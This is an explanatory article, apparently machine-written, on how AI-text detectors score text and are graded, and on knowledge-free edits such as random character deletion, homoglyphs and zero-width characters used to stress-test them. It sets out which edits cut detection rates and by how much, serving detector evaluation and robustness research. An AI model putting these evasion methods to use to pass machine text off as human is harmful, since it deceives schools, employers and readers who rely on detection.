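# Text attacks that need no dictionary or model, and what they show about AI-text detectors

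## How do AI-text detectors decide, and how are they scored?

An AI-text detector is a program that estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Schools use detectors to check essays, websites use them to screen product reviews, and some employers use them on job applications. Most detectors produce a score, and the vendor or the institution using the tool chooses the score at which a text counts as machine-written. To find out how far a detector can be trusted, researchers often alter texts and score them again. The alterations range from deleting letters at random to having a second language model rewrite everything. The meaning of a changed score depends on what the detector computes and how the researchers grade the detector.

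### Tokens and next-token probability

A tokenizer first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, the language model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Glimpse* (2024), a paper on detecting text from proprietary models, gives an example. After the word "President", a model assigns "Joe" a probability of 0.37, "Biden" 0.24 and "Donald" 0.11, and spreads the rest over the remaining vocabulary. "Joe" is therefore the most predictable way for the text to continue.

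Likelihood-based detectors collect these probabilities for the tokens that appear in a text. They need no labelled examples of human and machine writing, so they are also called zero-shot or training-free. They rely on the assumption that machines favour probable tokens more than people do. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) attributes this difference to the fact that a model learns the collective habits of many writers, while an individual chooses words for their meaning and purpose.

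The detector does not need the model that wrote the text. Outsiders could not see the full probabilities computed by ChatGPT or GPT-4, so Bao and colleagues scored text from those models with a smaller substitute model, on the theory that models trained on large bodies of human writing have much in common.

### From probabilities to a score

The simplest rule uses mean log-likelihood, which is the average of the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities. The natural logarithm of 0.37 is about −1.0 and that of 0.11 is about −2.2, so a text full of likely tokens has a higher average, which the detector treats as a sign of machine writing. The negative of this average is log-perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the model.

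Log-rank is the logarithm of a token's rank in the model's list of candidates, and it doesn't depend on the size of the token's probability. "Joe" ranks first, which gives a value of 0, and "Donald" ranks third, which gives about 1.1. A low average suggests that a machine wrote the text.

*DetectLLM* (Su, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023) combined log-likelihood and log-rank in the log-likelihood log-rank ratio (LRR), which divides the absolute value of the mean log-likelihood by the mean log-rank. A first-ranked token adds nothing to the denominator, but it adds to the numerator unless the model was certain of it. A text made mostly of first-ranked tokens therefore has a high ratio, which may be why machine text tends to score higher. On Wikipedia passages, averaged over seven language models, LRR reached an AUROC (a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect) of 0.89, against 0.81 for log-rank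 and 0.76 for log-likelihood. On stories and news, the gain over log-rank was only 0.01 or 0.02.

A detector that relies on raw predictability can mistake a chatbot's text for a human's when the request is unusual. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) calls this the capybara problem. If someone asks a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, the answer will be quite predictable given the request. But the detector scores the answer without the request, so the unusual pairing of "capybara" and "astrophysicist" makes the text seem unpredictable, and the detector labels it human. A better rule would compare the text with what a model could be expected to write in the same place.

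Fast-DetectGPT makes that comparison with alternative tokens. Its predecessor, DetectGPT, had a second model produce about a hundred slightly rewritten copies of the text and checked whether the original was more probable than the copies. Fast-DetectGPT leaves the text as it stands and, at every position, draws alternatives from the model's own list of candidates. The score is

(log-probability of the text − average log-probability of the alternatives) ÷ standard deviation of the alternatives.

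Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three candidate tokens at some position. Tokens drawn with those probabilities have an average log-probability of about −1.03. The top candidate is above that average, at −0.69, and the third is below it, at −1.61. The method adds up the differences between the text's actual tokens and these averages over a passage. In the experiments by Bao and colleagues, machine texts scored around 3 and human texts near 0. The method also ran about 340 times faster than DetectGPT.

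Binoculars, the detector that Hans and colleagues built, uses two closely related models, Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct. It divides the text's log-perplexity under one model by the cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one model's next-token predictions are under the other, averaged over the same text. The detector flags a text with a low ratio, because the text is hardly more surprising than a machine's own predictions. GPT-4's paragraph on the capybara had a higher perplexity than the average human text, but its Binoculars score was 0.73, well under the threshold of 0.901. This cross-perplexity baseline is closely related to the one that Fast-DetectGPT subtracts.

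### Detectors that learn from examples

A trained classifier learns from texts labelled as human or machine. According to *RADAR* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2023), OpenAI's early detector began with RoBERTa, a pretrained language model of modest size. The developers labelled web pages as human and GPT-2 samples as machine, then fine-tuned RoBERTa (continued its training) until it could tell the two apart. Another common version was trained on ChatGPT's answers. Developers don't specify what such a classifier should look for, so it learns whatever distinguishes the two sets of texts, including incidental differences in subject matter or quirks of the particular model that generated the machine text.

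Hu and colleagues train their detector, RADAR, against a paraphrasing model. The paraphraser rewrites machine text and is rewarded when the detector classifies the result as human. The detector trains on human text, original machine text and the paraphrases. The two models take turns training until the detector stops improving. When tested on text from a paraphraser not used in its training, RADAR had an AUROC about 32% above that of the best existing detector.

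It is still unclear whether trained classifiers or likelihood-based detectors work better on unfamiliar text. Bao and colleagues write that trained classifiers falter outside their training domains and that likelihood-based detectors are immune to this problem. Devalla, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that likelihood-based detectors did considerably worse on text from unseen generators in *IndicDetect*, a benchmark for Hindi, Telugu and Tamil. The two papers cover different languages and generators, so their findings don't necessarily conflict, but "immune" seems too strong.

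### Thresholds, and three ways to grade a detector

A detector compares the score with a threshold to decide whether to flag the text as machine-written. A false positive is a human text that it flags, and a false negative is a machine text that it doesn't. If higher scores mean "more machine-like", raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

AUROC evaluates a detector without requiring a threshold. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text.

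The detection rate at 1% false positives is the share of machine texts that score above a fixed threshold. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, set that threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores of unaltered human texts. They set it on half of the human texts and checked it on the other half, where it flagged 1.1% in one collection and 0.9% in another, close to the 1% target.

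Macro-F1, which Devalla and colleagues report alongside AUROC, also depends on a threshold. For each class, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of texts given the label that belong to the class) and recall (the share of texts in the class that are given the label). Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the human F1 and the machine F1.

These measures can disagree badly. In a hypothetical example, a detector scores five human texts and five machine texts from 0 to 100. It flags texts as machine-written using a threshold of 55, which leaves all the human texts unflagged. An edit then lowers the machine texts' scores.

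| Pair | Human text | Machine text, unaltered | Machine text, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 60 | 45 |
| 2 | 20 | 70 | 51 |
| 3 | 30 | 80 | 52 |
| 4 | 40 | 85 | 53 |
| 5 | 50 | 90 | 54 |

Before the edit, every machine text scores higher than every human text, so AUROC is 1.0, and the detector flags all five machine texts. After the edit, the machine text still scores higher in 24 of the 25 human–machine pairs (the exception is a machine text at 45 and a human text at 50), so AUROC is 0.96, but the detector flags none of the machine texts. Macro-F1 falls from 1.0 to 0.33. A researcher who refits the threshold to just above 50 brings macro-F1 back to 0.90 and sees little effect from the edit. A school checking next week's essays can't refit the threshold this way because it doesn't know which essays are machine-written.

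One unusually high human score can hurt a detector's results in a similar way, even without any edits. If the highest human score rises from 50 to 95 and the machine scores stay the same, AUROC is 0.80, and any threshold high enough to avoid flagging any of the five human texts flags no machine texts either.

Real detectors behave like this. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, a working paper without peer review, tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an open RoBERTa classifier on 1,992 human passages in six genres, with matching passages from each of four language models. On text by Claude Opus 4, Originality.ai had an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every genre. At a threshold of 0.5 it still missed 37% of the passages. It had ranked the texts almost perfectly and simply given many of them low scores. For novels the best cut-off was about 0.003, and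 there it missed 0.2%. (Jabarian and Imas found that cut-off on the same passages, so it is a best case.)

In Shill and Nandi's comparison, RADAR had a slightly higher AUROC than Binoculars on unaltered text (0.874 against 0.854), but at a 1% false positive rate RADAR caught 24% of the machine texts and Binoculars caught 74%. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. After a paraphrasing model rewrote the machine texts, Binoculars' AUROC rose to 0.935 while its detection rate fell to 68%. Hans and colleagues had already argued that AUROC and F1 are inadequate on their own, because the worst harm usually comes from accusing a human writer.

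### How well detectors do on unaltered text

Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution first decide the highest false-positive rate it will accept, which they call a policy cap, and then set each detector's threshold to stay under it. A cap of 0.5% allows five wrongful flags per thousand human texts. Only Pangram met that cap without a large loss in detection. Under a cap of 0.01%, it still missed only about 1% of the text from most models, while GPTZero and Originality.ai did poorly at that cap and much better at a cap of 1%. However, the sample of 1,992 passages is too small to measure a rate of 0.01%, which would be a fifth of one passage, so in this sample the cap amounts to allowing no false positives.

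At ordinary thresholds (0.1 to 0.9), each commercial tool flagged fewer than 1% of the human passages. The open RoBERTa classifier flagged about 90% or more of them, which is perhaps unsurprising because it was trained on output from GPT-2, a 2019 model. Researchers still use such classifiers as baselines, so a reader who sees "RoBERTa" in a results table should check what it was trained on.

Epoch AI, a research institute, tested the three commercial tools more recently, using the versions available in June 2026. It collected 495 human passages of about 500 words from 99 authors, split evenly between blogs, fiction and scientific writing, all from before 2022. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then generated 297 passages from plain prompts such as "Write a short story about a lost dog", and another 297 from prompts that included five passages by a particular author and an instruction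 to imitate the style.

The detectors caught almost all of the plainly prompted text. GPTZero did worst, missing 2 of 297 passages (0.7%). On the imitations, Pangram missed 30 passages, GPTZero 32 and Originality.ai 53, an average of about 13%. Most of the misses were in scientific writing, where the detectors missed between 24% and 29% of the imitations. Epoch AI counted a verdict of "Mixed" as a miss because no passage had two authors. Counting it as a detection would lower Pangram's miss rate from 10.1% to 6.1% and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%.

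Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages. Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8%, and 16 of those were fiction. Its 3.8% rate is more than ten times the rate Jabarian and Imas had measured for the same company's detector at fixed thresholds. Their fiction came from novels published before 2000, while Epoch AI's came from short-story writers, and the software may have changed between the two tests. A false-positive rate describes how one version of a detector performs on one collection of texts, and it can be a poor predictor of the rate on another collection.

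A detector's accuracy depends on how the text was generated and how long it is. In Shill and Nandi's data, Binoculars separated ChatGPT's text from human text perfectly (AUROC 1.000) but did worse than chance (0.430) on randomly sampled output from MPT, an older model. When they cut texts to 50 words, Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate at 1% false positives dropped from 72% to 32%.

### Stress tests

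In a stress test, testers score texts of known origin, make a controlled change and score again, ideally with the same threshold. The change may be a new subject, a new generator or an edit to the text. The more of a detector's verdicts stay the same, the more robust it is. Jabarian and Imas compare this to banking, where regulators test how a balance sheet would hold up in a crisis, and they want detector audits to be as routine and public.

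Jabarian and Imas's own results show why good performance on ordinary text cannot replace such a test. On unaltered passages by GPT-4.1, at a threshold of 0.5, GPTZero missed about 0.3% and Pangram 1.3%, so a buyer who cared most about catching that model would have picked GPTZero. But when the researchers ran the machine texts through StealthGPT, a commercial rewriting tool, GPTZero missed around half or more in most genres, while Pangram's miss rate stayed low.

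Accuracy on unaltered text measures how many texts fall on the correct side of the threshold, but not how close they are to it or which features put them there. In the invented table, the detector correctly flags the machine texts scoring 60 and 90, but if an edit lowered both scores by ten points, it would miss the first text and still catch the second. How much an edit lowers the score depends on how the detector computes it. Making tokens less probable directly lowers mean log-likelihood, but may have little effect on a classifier that has learned to recognise a style.

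Epoch AI's figures therefore don't show how edits affect detection. Its imitations were new texts written to a harder brief, and it did not try paraphrasing tools or manual editing. Devalla and colleagues tested seven kinds of edits, applied only to machine text. They concluded that the main weakness of existing detectors in their three languages was robustness, not peak accuracy. The overall drop under attack was largest in Hindi.

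## When does a text attack need no outside knowledge?

Deleting letters at random requires only the text and a source of random numbers. Replacing words with synonyms also requires a list of synonyms, and paraphrasing requires a language model. Researchers call all of these edits attacks, even when the only purpose is to test a detector. In much of the literature, an adversarial text must also change the classifier's output while keeping the meaning. *CRYPTEXT* (2023), which describes a database of character changes made by people, drops the requirement to change the output and calls any such altered text a perturbation. "Attack" has the same loose sense here, so a deletion that leaves the detector's output unchanged still counts as an attack.

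### Four questions

Four questions settle whether an attack needs outside knowledge:

- Does it need a prepared word list?
- Does it need a trained model?
- Does it need the detector's scores?
- Does it need access to the language model that generated the text, or knowledge of it?

An attack is knowledge-free if the answer to all four questions is no. The questions are separate because an attack can fail just one of them. For example, changing American spellings to British ones takes a word list, and paraphrasing takes a model. Changing random letters and keeping only the changes that lower the detector's score takes neither, but it does require access to the detector.

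Wang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Stumbling Blocks*, tested emoji co-generation, an attack that depends only on the generator. The tester forces the generator to produce an emoji after each sentence, then deletes the emojis once the text is finished. Wang and colleagues call this attack "model-free" because it uses no second language model. But it can't be used on existing text, because the tester has to intervene while the generator is choosing its tokens.

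Other labels also cover only some of the four questions. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of more than six million texts, describes its eleven attacks as "black-box" and "query-free". It assumes an adversary who gets one attempt and knows nothing about the detector. That rules out attacks that consult the detector's scores, but it allows lists and models, and one of the eleven attacks paraphrases the text with an 11-billion-parameter model. "Black-box" alone rules out less. It usually means that the attacker can't see a model's internal workings, but they may still see its scores.

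### What "non-parametric" means here

Knowledge-free attacks are sometimes called "non-parametric". A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training, so a non-parametric attack in this sense uses no learned numbers. The usage is unsettled, and the word doesn't appear in the appendix where Devalla and colleagues define their seven attacks, or in the definitions by Dugan and colleagues or Wang and colleagues.

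The name is also easy to misread, because most of these attacks have settings. *From Hero to Zéroe* (2020), a benchmark of ten low-level attacks such as character edits, sets each attack's strength with a probability between 0 and 1. At 0.2, the attack is meant to change a fifth of the tokens. That probability is a parameter in the everyday sense, but it is chosen by a person rather than learned by a model.

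In statistics, "non-parametric" has an older, unrelated meaning. It describes a method that doesn't assume the data follow a particular distribution, such as a bell curve. AUROC is non-parametric in this sense because it depends only on the order of the scores. Some detectors use non-parametric tests to judge whether two sets of texts could have come from the same source. Any attack, whether or not it needs outside knowledge, can be run against these detectors or any others.

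### Thirty attacks from three benchmarks

The table below covers the eleven attacks in *RAID*, the twelve in *Stumbling Blocks* and the seven in *IndicDetect*, with similar attacks sharing a row. None of the thirty uses the detector's scores.

| Attack | Dugan and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Devalla and colleagues | Needs beyond the text | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting random characters | | | ✓ | Nothing | Knowledge-free |
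| Random typos | | ✓ | | Nothing | Knowledge-free |
| Adding spaces | ✓ | | ✓ | Nothing | Knowledge-free |
| Switching upper and lower case | ✓ | | | Nothing | Knowledge-free |
| Changing digits | ✓ | | | Nothing | Knowledge-free |
| Inserting zero-width or formatting characters | ✓ | ✓ | | One or a few known characters | Borderline, counted as knowledge-free |
| Adding paragraph breaks | ✓ | | ✓ | A way to find sentence ends | Borderline, counted as knowledge-free |
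| Homoglyphs | ✓ | ✓ | | A table of lookalikes | Borderline, not knowledge-free |
| Deleting articles | ✓ | | | A list of three words | Borderline, not knowledge-free |
| Alternative spellings | ✓ | | ✓ | A word list | Dictionary-based |
| Listed misspellings, random choice of variant | | | ✓ | A word list | Dictionary-based |
| Listed misspellings, words chosen by a model | ✓ | | | A word list and a model | Dictionary-based and model-based |
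| Synonyms from a dictionary | | ✓ | ✓ | A word list | Dictionary-based |
| Synonyms from a model | ✓ | ✓ | | A model | Model-based |
| Rewriting short spans | | ✓ | | A model | Model-based |
| Paraphrasing each sentence | | ✓ | | A model | Model-based |
| Paraphrasing across sentences | ✓ | ✓ | | A model | Model-based |
| Translating to Chinese and back | | | ✓ | A translation model | Model-based |
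| Paraphrasing the prompt | | ✓ | | A model and the ability to prompt the generator | Acts before generation |
| Giving the generator human and machine examples | | ✓ | | Example texts and the ability to prompt the generator | Acts before generation |
| Prompting for substituted characters, then restoring them | | ✓ | | The ability to prompt the generator | Acts before generation |
| Emoji co-generation | | ✓ | | Control over the generator's token choices | Acts during generation |
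| Typo co-generation | | ✓ | | Control over the generator's token choices | Acts during generation |

The synonym attack of Wang and colleagues appears in two rows because one version uses a static dictionary and the other uses a language model. Unlike the table, they mark two of the prompting attacks, the example-text and substituted-character attacks, as not model-free, although the descriptions mention no model apart from the generator.

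Attacks with the same name can work differently. Dugan and colleagues find synonyms by hiding each token and asking BERT, a model trained to fill in blanks, for its twenty likeliest replacements. They then discard candidates with the wrong part of speech or too little similarity to the original. Devalla and colleagues look words up in a list. So the drops in accuracy under "synonym swap" in the two benchmarks aren't directly comparable.

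An attack that needs no outside knowledge can still change what the text means. For example, the digit attack in *RAID* replaces digits with random ones, which can make a correct date or price wrong.

### The borderline cases

For practical purposes, an attack needs outside knowledge if someone has to compile information for it and the attack's effect depends on what they include. A stricter rule that allowed only the text and random choices would exclude almost every attack, because even adding a space requires knowing which character is a space.

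Inserting zero-width spaces needs no outside knowledge. Dugan and colleagues insert this character before and after every visible one, so the tester doesn't have to compile anything. The formatting attack of Wang and colleagues uses a few more characters, such as line breaks and vertical tabs, but it also needs no knowledge of the language.

Homoglyph attacks need outside knowledge because they rely on a table of lookalike letters. The table used in *RAID* covers 22 letters, counting capitals separately, and Dugan and colleagues kept only lookalikes that an untrained eye can't detect, which is a human judgement. Lookalikes for English letters mostly come from Cyrillic, and a tester working in Tamil would need a different table. *Attacking Neural Text Detectors* (Wolff and Wolff, 2020) replaced 1.5% of the characters in each text, and the share of machine texts a detector caught fell from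 97% to between 14% and 42%, depending on the choice of letters. Still, a homoglyph table contains no words, so the attack has more in common with random character edits than with synonym swapping.

Deleting articles is harder to classify, but it makes more sense to treat it as an attack with a very small dictionary. It relies on knowing that the English articles are "a", "an" and "the", even though no English speaker needs to look them up. Hindi has no word for "the", so a tester would have to choose other short Hindi words to delete, and that choice would affect the result.

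To add paragraph breaks, the tester has to know where sentences end. Dugan and colleagues use Punkt, a sentence splitter that learns abbreviations from unlabelled text, so strictly speaking they use a trained model. Devalla and colleagues use a splitter for the language where one exists and a simple pattern rule elsewhere. Since the splitter only finds the places where a break could go, and chance decides which of them get one, counting the attack as knowledge-free seems reasonable. (The main text of *IndicDetect* describes a different attack, which inserts whole paragraphs from the same subject area and would need a supply of other texts. The table follows the formula in the appendix, which only adds breaks.)

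Some misspelling attacks need outside knowledge and others don't. Wang and colleagues create typos by inserting, deleting, substituting and transposing characters, which a tester can do at random. Devalla and colleagues take misspellings from a list. Dugan and colleagues do the same in *RAID* to avoid arousing a human reader's suspicion, and they point out that people rarely misspell words such as "the" or "him". Such a list contains information about human habits that a random typo generator lacks. *RAID* also uses a model, GPT-2 small, to choose which words to misspell.

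### Random edits in chosen places

Character noise is older than AI-text detection. According to *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (2021), Belinkov and Bisk badly misled machine-translation systems by swapping letters, shuffling the middle of a word, shuffling the whole word or imitating keyboard slips. The swaps and shuffles need only the text, but imitating keyboard slips also requires a map of which keys are neighbours.

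Later attacks on classifiers often combined random edits with a deliberate choice of where to put them. DeepWordBug, which Ji Gao and colleagues published in 2018, first uses the classifier's scores to estimate how much each word contributes to the prediction. It then makes small character edits to the highest-ranked words, such as deleting a letter or swapping two letters. The edits need no outside knowledge, but the attack is query-based because the classifier's scores determine which words change.

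*TextAttack* (2020), a software framework for building attacks, makes the same separation explicit by listing each recipe's "transformation" (the kinds of edit) apart from its "search method" (the procedure for choosing words). One recipe is for TextBugger, another attack from the same period. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (2021), a survey, lists TextBugger's five kinds of edit: inserting a space, deleting a random character, swapping two characters, substituting a lookalike and substituting a word of similar meaning. A tester could apply the space, deletion and swap edits with no outside knowledge. But the recipe's search method ranks words by their effect on the classifier, and another rule uses a trained sentence encoder to reject edits that change the meaning too much.

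An attacker can also use the model itself to choose where to edit. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020) describes an attack that guided four character operations with the model's gradients, which indicate how sensitive its output is to each part of the input. In the black-box version, the attackers picked characters at random. A reader who sees that "a few character edits" fooled a classifier should therefore check how the attackers chose the characters, because a search for the most damaging places can succeed with a few edits where random placement would need many.

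Wolff and Wolff used lookalike characters and misspellings to attack AI-text detectors. A RoBERTa classifier detected 97.44% of 5,000 texts written by GPT-2. Its detection rate fell to 0.26% when they replaced every occurrence of two common letters with lookalikes, and to 22.68% when they instead misspelled a random 5% of the words using a Wikipedia list of common errors.

Wolff and Wolff also measured where each word ranked among GPT-2's predictions, using 50 texts of each kind. The average rank was 14 for machine text, 128 for human text and 371 for machine text with lookalike characters. The altered texts were further from ordinary machine text than human texts were, but they didn't resemble human writing either. They concluded that such detectors learn what is typical of machine text and label everything else human. This is plausible, but it is based on one small comparison with a model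 from 2019.

Neither attack is strictly free of outside knowledge. Both use a list, and Wolff and Wolff found the most effective letters by trying several combinations on the RoBERTa detector, so they designed the attack partly from that detector's output. They then tried the same letters on a different detector, GROVER. Before the attack, GROVER labeled 19 of 20 texts "quite sure" to be by a machine, and afterward it gave only 3 that label. With misspellings, on another 20 texts, the number fell from 19 to 8. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that the effect didn't depend entirely on choosing the letters with the first detector.

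### Why testers use knowledge-free attacks

Attacks that need no model take less computation. *RAID* contains eleven altered versions of each of about 524,000 texts. Paraphrasing required running every text through an 11-billion-parameter model, while adding extra spaces required no model.

*MarkMyWords* (Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark for testing watermarks, which are hidden patterns that a language model leaves in its output so that software can recognise it later. Piet and colleagues don't formally rank the ways an attacker can alter text, but they describe randomly removing, duplicating or swapping words as easy. Replacing words with synonyms is harder, and paraphrasing can be difficult and expensive because the attacker needs a good language model without a watermark. They consider these differences important because a student who cheats to save time is unlikely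 to do anything technically demanding.

Their comments on translation complicate this ordering. They call translating a text into another language and back easy because anyone can use Google Translate, even though it relies on a large trained model. Almost anyone can carry out a knowledge-free attack, but attacks that depend on a great deal of outside knowledge can also be easy once a company offers them as a free service. A school therefore can't use the four questions to work out which attacks its students are likely to try.

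Knowledge-free attacks are also easy to repeat. With the same text, settings and random seed (the number that starts a random sequence), the same program produces the same edits. Piet and colleagues report that their benchmark gives identical results for a given seed and watermark key, except for outside components such as paraphrasing by GPT, which they keep out of the core benchmark. Devalla and colleagues paraphrase text with Google's translation service. They can publish the results, but if Google changes the service, another laboratory can't paraphrase new texts in quite the same way.

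A knowledge-free attack also has no built-in connection to any detector. A query-based attack searches for one detector's weak points, so two detectors may face different edits. Even a query-free attack can accidentally favour some detectors. The misspelling attack in *RAID* changes the candidate words to which GPT-2 small assigns the highest probability. GLTR, a detector in the same benchmark, bases its verdict on the probability GPT-2 small assigns to each token. The attack may therefore damage GLTR more than a detector that uses another model, even though Dugan and colleagues assume an attacker who knows nothing about the detector. Random deletion can also hurt some detectors more than others, but it selects the deletions without using a detector or its underlying model.

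The lack of a word list can matter most for languages with few ready-made resources. Devalla and colleagues needed lists of alternative spellings, misspellings and synonyms in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil. According to their main text, a language model generated the entries from frequent words in the dataset, while the appendix describes the synonym list as hand-curated and the alternative-spelling list as manually edited. In the published samples, three of the four Tamil words have the same variants in the alternative-spelling list as in the misspelling list, and some entries replace a word with itself. Replacing a word with itself leaves the text unchanged, which can make a detector appear more robust than it is.

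Deleting characters avoids this problem because it works on any script, though the damage to a word may vary by script. Some other edits that need no outside knowledge work on fewer scripts. Hindi, Telugu and Tamil have no capital letters, so the case-switching attack from *RAID* would do nothing to them. Chinese doesn't normally put spaces between words, so an attack that lengthens existing spaces would have few to lengthen.

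## What does random character deletion do to a text?

Devalla and colleagues define random character deletion as dropping each character in a text independently with probability p, the attack's only setting. The remaining characters close up, leaving no gaps. Their formula makes no exception for spaces or punctuation, so deleting a space can join two words.

### How many characters disappear

In a text of n characters, the expected number of deletions is np. The actual number varies from run to run, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). At p = 0.05, a text of 2,000 characters (a little over 300 words) loses 100 characters on average. The standard deviation is just under 10, so about 95% of runs delete between 81 and 119 characters.

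The share of characters deleted varies more in short texts. A 200-character message loses 10 characters on average, but one message might easily lose 5 and another 15. To avoid this, a tester can delete exactly the expected number of characters at random positions, or repeat the attack with several random seeds and average the results.

The number of deletions also equals the Levenshtein distance between the two texts, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. Wang and colleagues use this distance as their main measure of how much an editing attack changes a text.

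### Why a small character rate is a large word rate

A word of L letters survives only if the program keeps every one of them, which happens with probability (1 − p)^L. For five-letter words in a text of 2,000 characters, this gives:

| p | Expected deletions | Standard deviation | Words intact | Words damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20 | 4.4 | 95.1% | 4.9% |
| 0.05 | 100 | 9.7 | 77.4% | 22.6% |
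| 0.10 | 200 | 13.4 | 59.0% | 41.0% |
| 0.20 | 400 | 17.9 | 32.8% | 67.2% |
| 0.50 | 1,000 | 22.4 | 3.1% | 96.9% |

When the deletion probability p is small, the share of L-letter words that are damaged is roughly L times p, so five-letter words are damaged at nearly five times the character rate. At p = 0.05, the exact share is 22.6% rather than 25% because some words lose more than one letter. About nine in ten of the damaged words lose exactly one.

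At a deletion probability of p = 0.5, a five-letter word has a 1 in 32 chance of surviving intact and the same chance of disappearing. On average, it keeps two and a half letters.

Longer words are more likely to be damaged. At p = 0.05, a two-letter word has a 90% chance of staying intact, and a ten-letter word has a 60% chance. Short English words are mostly ones like "of" and "to", so deletion is more likely to damage the words that show what the text is about. It can also remove the spaces between words. For a five-letter word to stay intact and separate from its neighbours, its five letters and the spaces on either side must all survive, which has a 70% chance at p = 0.05.

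A phrase such as "5% noise" can mean that 5% of characters are deleted or that 5% of words lose a letter each. A text of 2,000 characters would lose about 100 characters in the first case and about 17 in the second. The benchmark *From Hero to Zéroe* sets its attack strength by the token. To damage only 5% of five-letter words by random deletion, a tester would have to set p, the probability of deleting each character, at about 0.01.

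### What happens to the tokens

A common English word often has its own token. A misspelled version usually doesn't, so the tokenizer builds it from shorter pieces. In *Character-Level Perturbations Disrupt LLM Watermarks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the number of tokens that a single edit affects its "attack range". They observe that character edits often split one token into several, which gives them a wider range than swapping whole words. They study watermark removal, but a tokenizer splits a misspelled word the same way whatever the detector does with the tokens.

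Zhang and colleagues also report that tokens in C4, a large collection of web text, average 5.18 characters. That is about the length of the five-letter word in the table, so deletion at p = 0.05 should alter roughly 23% of tokens.

Consider "government", using an invented split and invented probabilities. (A real tokenizer might cut the word elsewhere.) Suppose that a passage has ten tokens, that "government" is one of them with a probability of 0.4, and that the other nine have an average log-probability of −2.0. The mean log-likelihood of the passage is then −1.89. Deletion removes the first "e", and the tokenizer cuts "govrnment" into three pieces:

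| Piece | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| gov | 0.01 | −4.6 |
| rn | 0.001 | −6.9 |
| ment | 0.6 | −0.5 |

The passage now has twelve tokens and a mean of −2.50. One missing letter has lowered the mean by 0.61, even with the other nine tokens held fixed. The three pieces of the misspelled word contribute unequally. "Gov" is an unusual way to continue the sentence and "rn" is a very unusual way to continue "gov", but "ment" is then quite easy to predict.

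Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026) point out in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* that a few altered tokens with extreme scores can outweigh the evidence from the rest of a text. The "rn" in this example is such a token.

Deleting a character can also change a language model's predictions for later tokens, because the model predicts each token from the ones before it. Li and colleagues use a simplified model in which each prediction depends on the previous K tokens, so one altered token can affect the next K predictions. Modern language models use far more context, so the effect can reach further.

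Intact stretches of context quickly become rare. Five consecutive five-letter words, with the spaces between them, take up 29 characters. At p = 0.05, the chance that all 29 survive is about 23%, even though more than three-quarters of the individual words are undamaged.

The effect on later predictions is harder to estimate. After a damaged word, the model may assign a lower probability to an ordinary continuation. But language models are trained on plenty of badly typed text, so after several misspellings a model may assign a higher probability to further ones. Multiplying the effect of one damaged word by the number of damaged words could therefore give quite a poor estimate for the whole text.

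### How the other knowledge-free edits compare

The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* groups character edits into swapping, scrambling, deleting, inserting and replacing. All five can break up a token, but they differ more in how readable they leave the text.

Inserting a random letter turns "government" into something like "govxernment". The tokenizer splits the word, much as it does after a deletion, but all the original letters remain in order, so a reader only has to ignore the extra one.

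Swapping two neighbouring letters can turn "government" into "govenrment". The word keeps all its letters, and the swap has no effect when the two neighbours are identical, as in the middle of "letter". Levenshtein distance has no swap operation, so swapping two different letters normally counts as two edits and a deletion as one. If a tester allows each attack the same edit distance, swaps will damage about half as many words as deletions.

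In the version that Devalla and colleagues define, extra spaces only lengthen existing gaps, so the words stay intact. (Their main text also mentions deleting spaces, but their formula doesn't include this.) The tokens can still change, because many tokenizers store a word together with the space before it. Inserting a space inside a word, as the TextBugger attack does, is more destructive and works like inserting a letter.

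With the spacing formula, too, the real rate can differ from the stated one. At a setting of 20%, the program makes a number of picks equal to a fifth of the gaps, but it can pick the same gap twice, so in a long text it lengthens about 18% of them.

Changing the case of a letter in the middle of a word, as in "goverNment", usually splits the word into more tokens. Capitalizing the first letter may have less effect, since "Government" is common enough to have its own token. Either change barely affects how well a person can read the text.

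Changing digits at random has nearly the opposite effect from deleting characters. One digit is often about as plausible to a language model as another, so the tokens may look quite normal, and the reader cannot tell that a figure is wrong.

Li and colleagues measured how many tokens the edits in *RAID* changed, using the Falcon tokenizer and 5,149 texts for each edit. Shill and Nandi compared the trigrams (sequences of three consecutive characters) in altered and original *RAID* texts, where a similarity of 1 means a complete match. The last column of the table is a judgement based on how each edit works, not a measurement.

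| Edit in *RAID* | Median token edit rate (Li and colleagues) | Trigram similarity (Shill and Nandi) | What a reader notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random digits | 0% | 0.979 | Nothing, but figures may be wrong |
| Changed case | 4.0% | 0.948 | Odd capitals |
| Paragraph breaks | 5.1% | 0.974 | A different layout |
| Extra spaces | 12.4% | 0.930 | Some wide gaps |
| Zero-width characters | 98.4% | 0.000 | Usually nothing |

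The median for random digits is zero because the edit left 54% of the texts unchanged. A detector's average result under this attack therefore includes its results on unaltered texts.

Zero-width insertion produces the most extreme figures. It puts invisible characters between all the visible ones, so no trigram survives and the similarity falls to zero, but the page looks the same to the reader. A measure of character damage can therefore be a very poor guide to what a reader sees.

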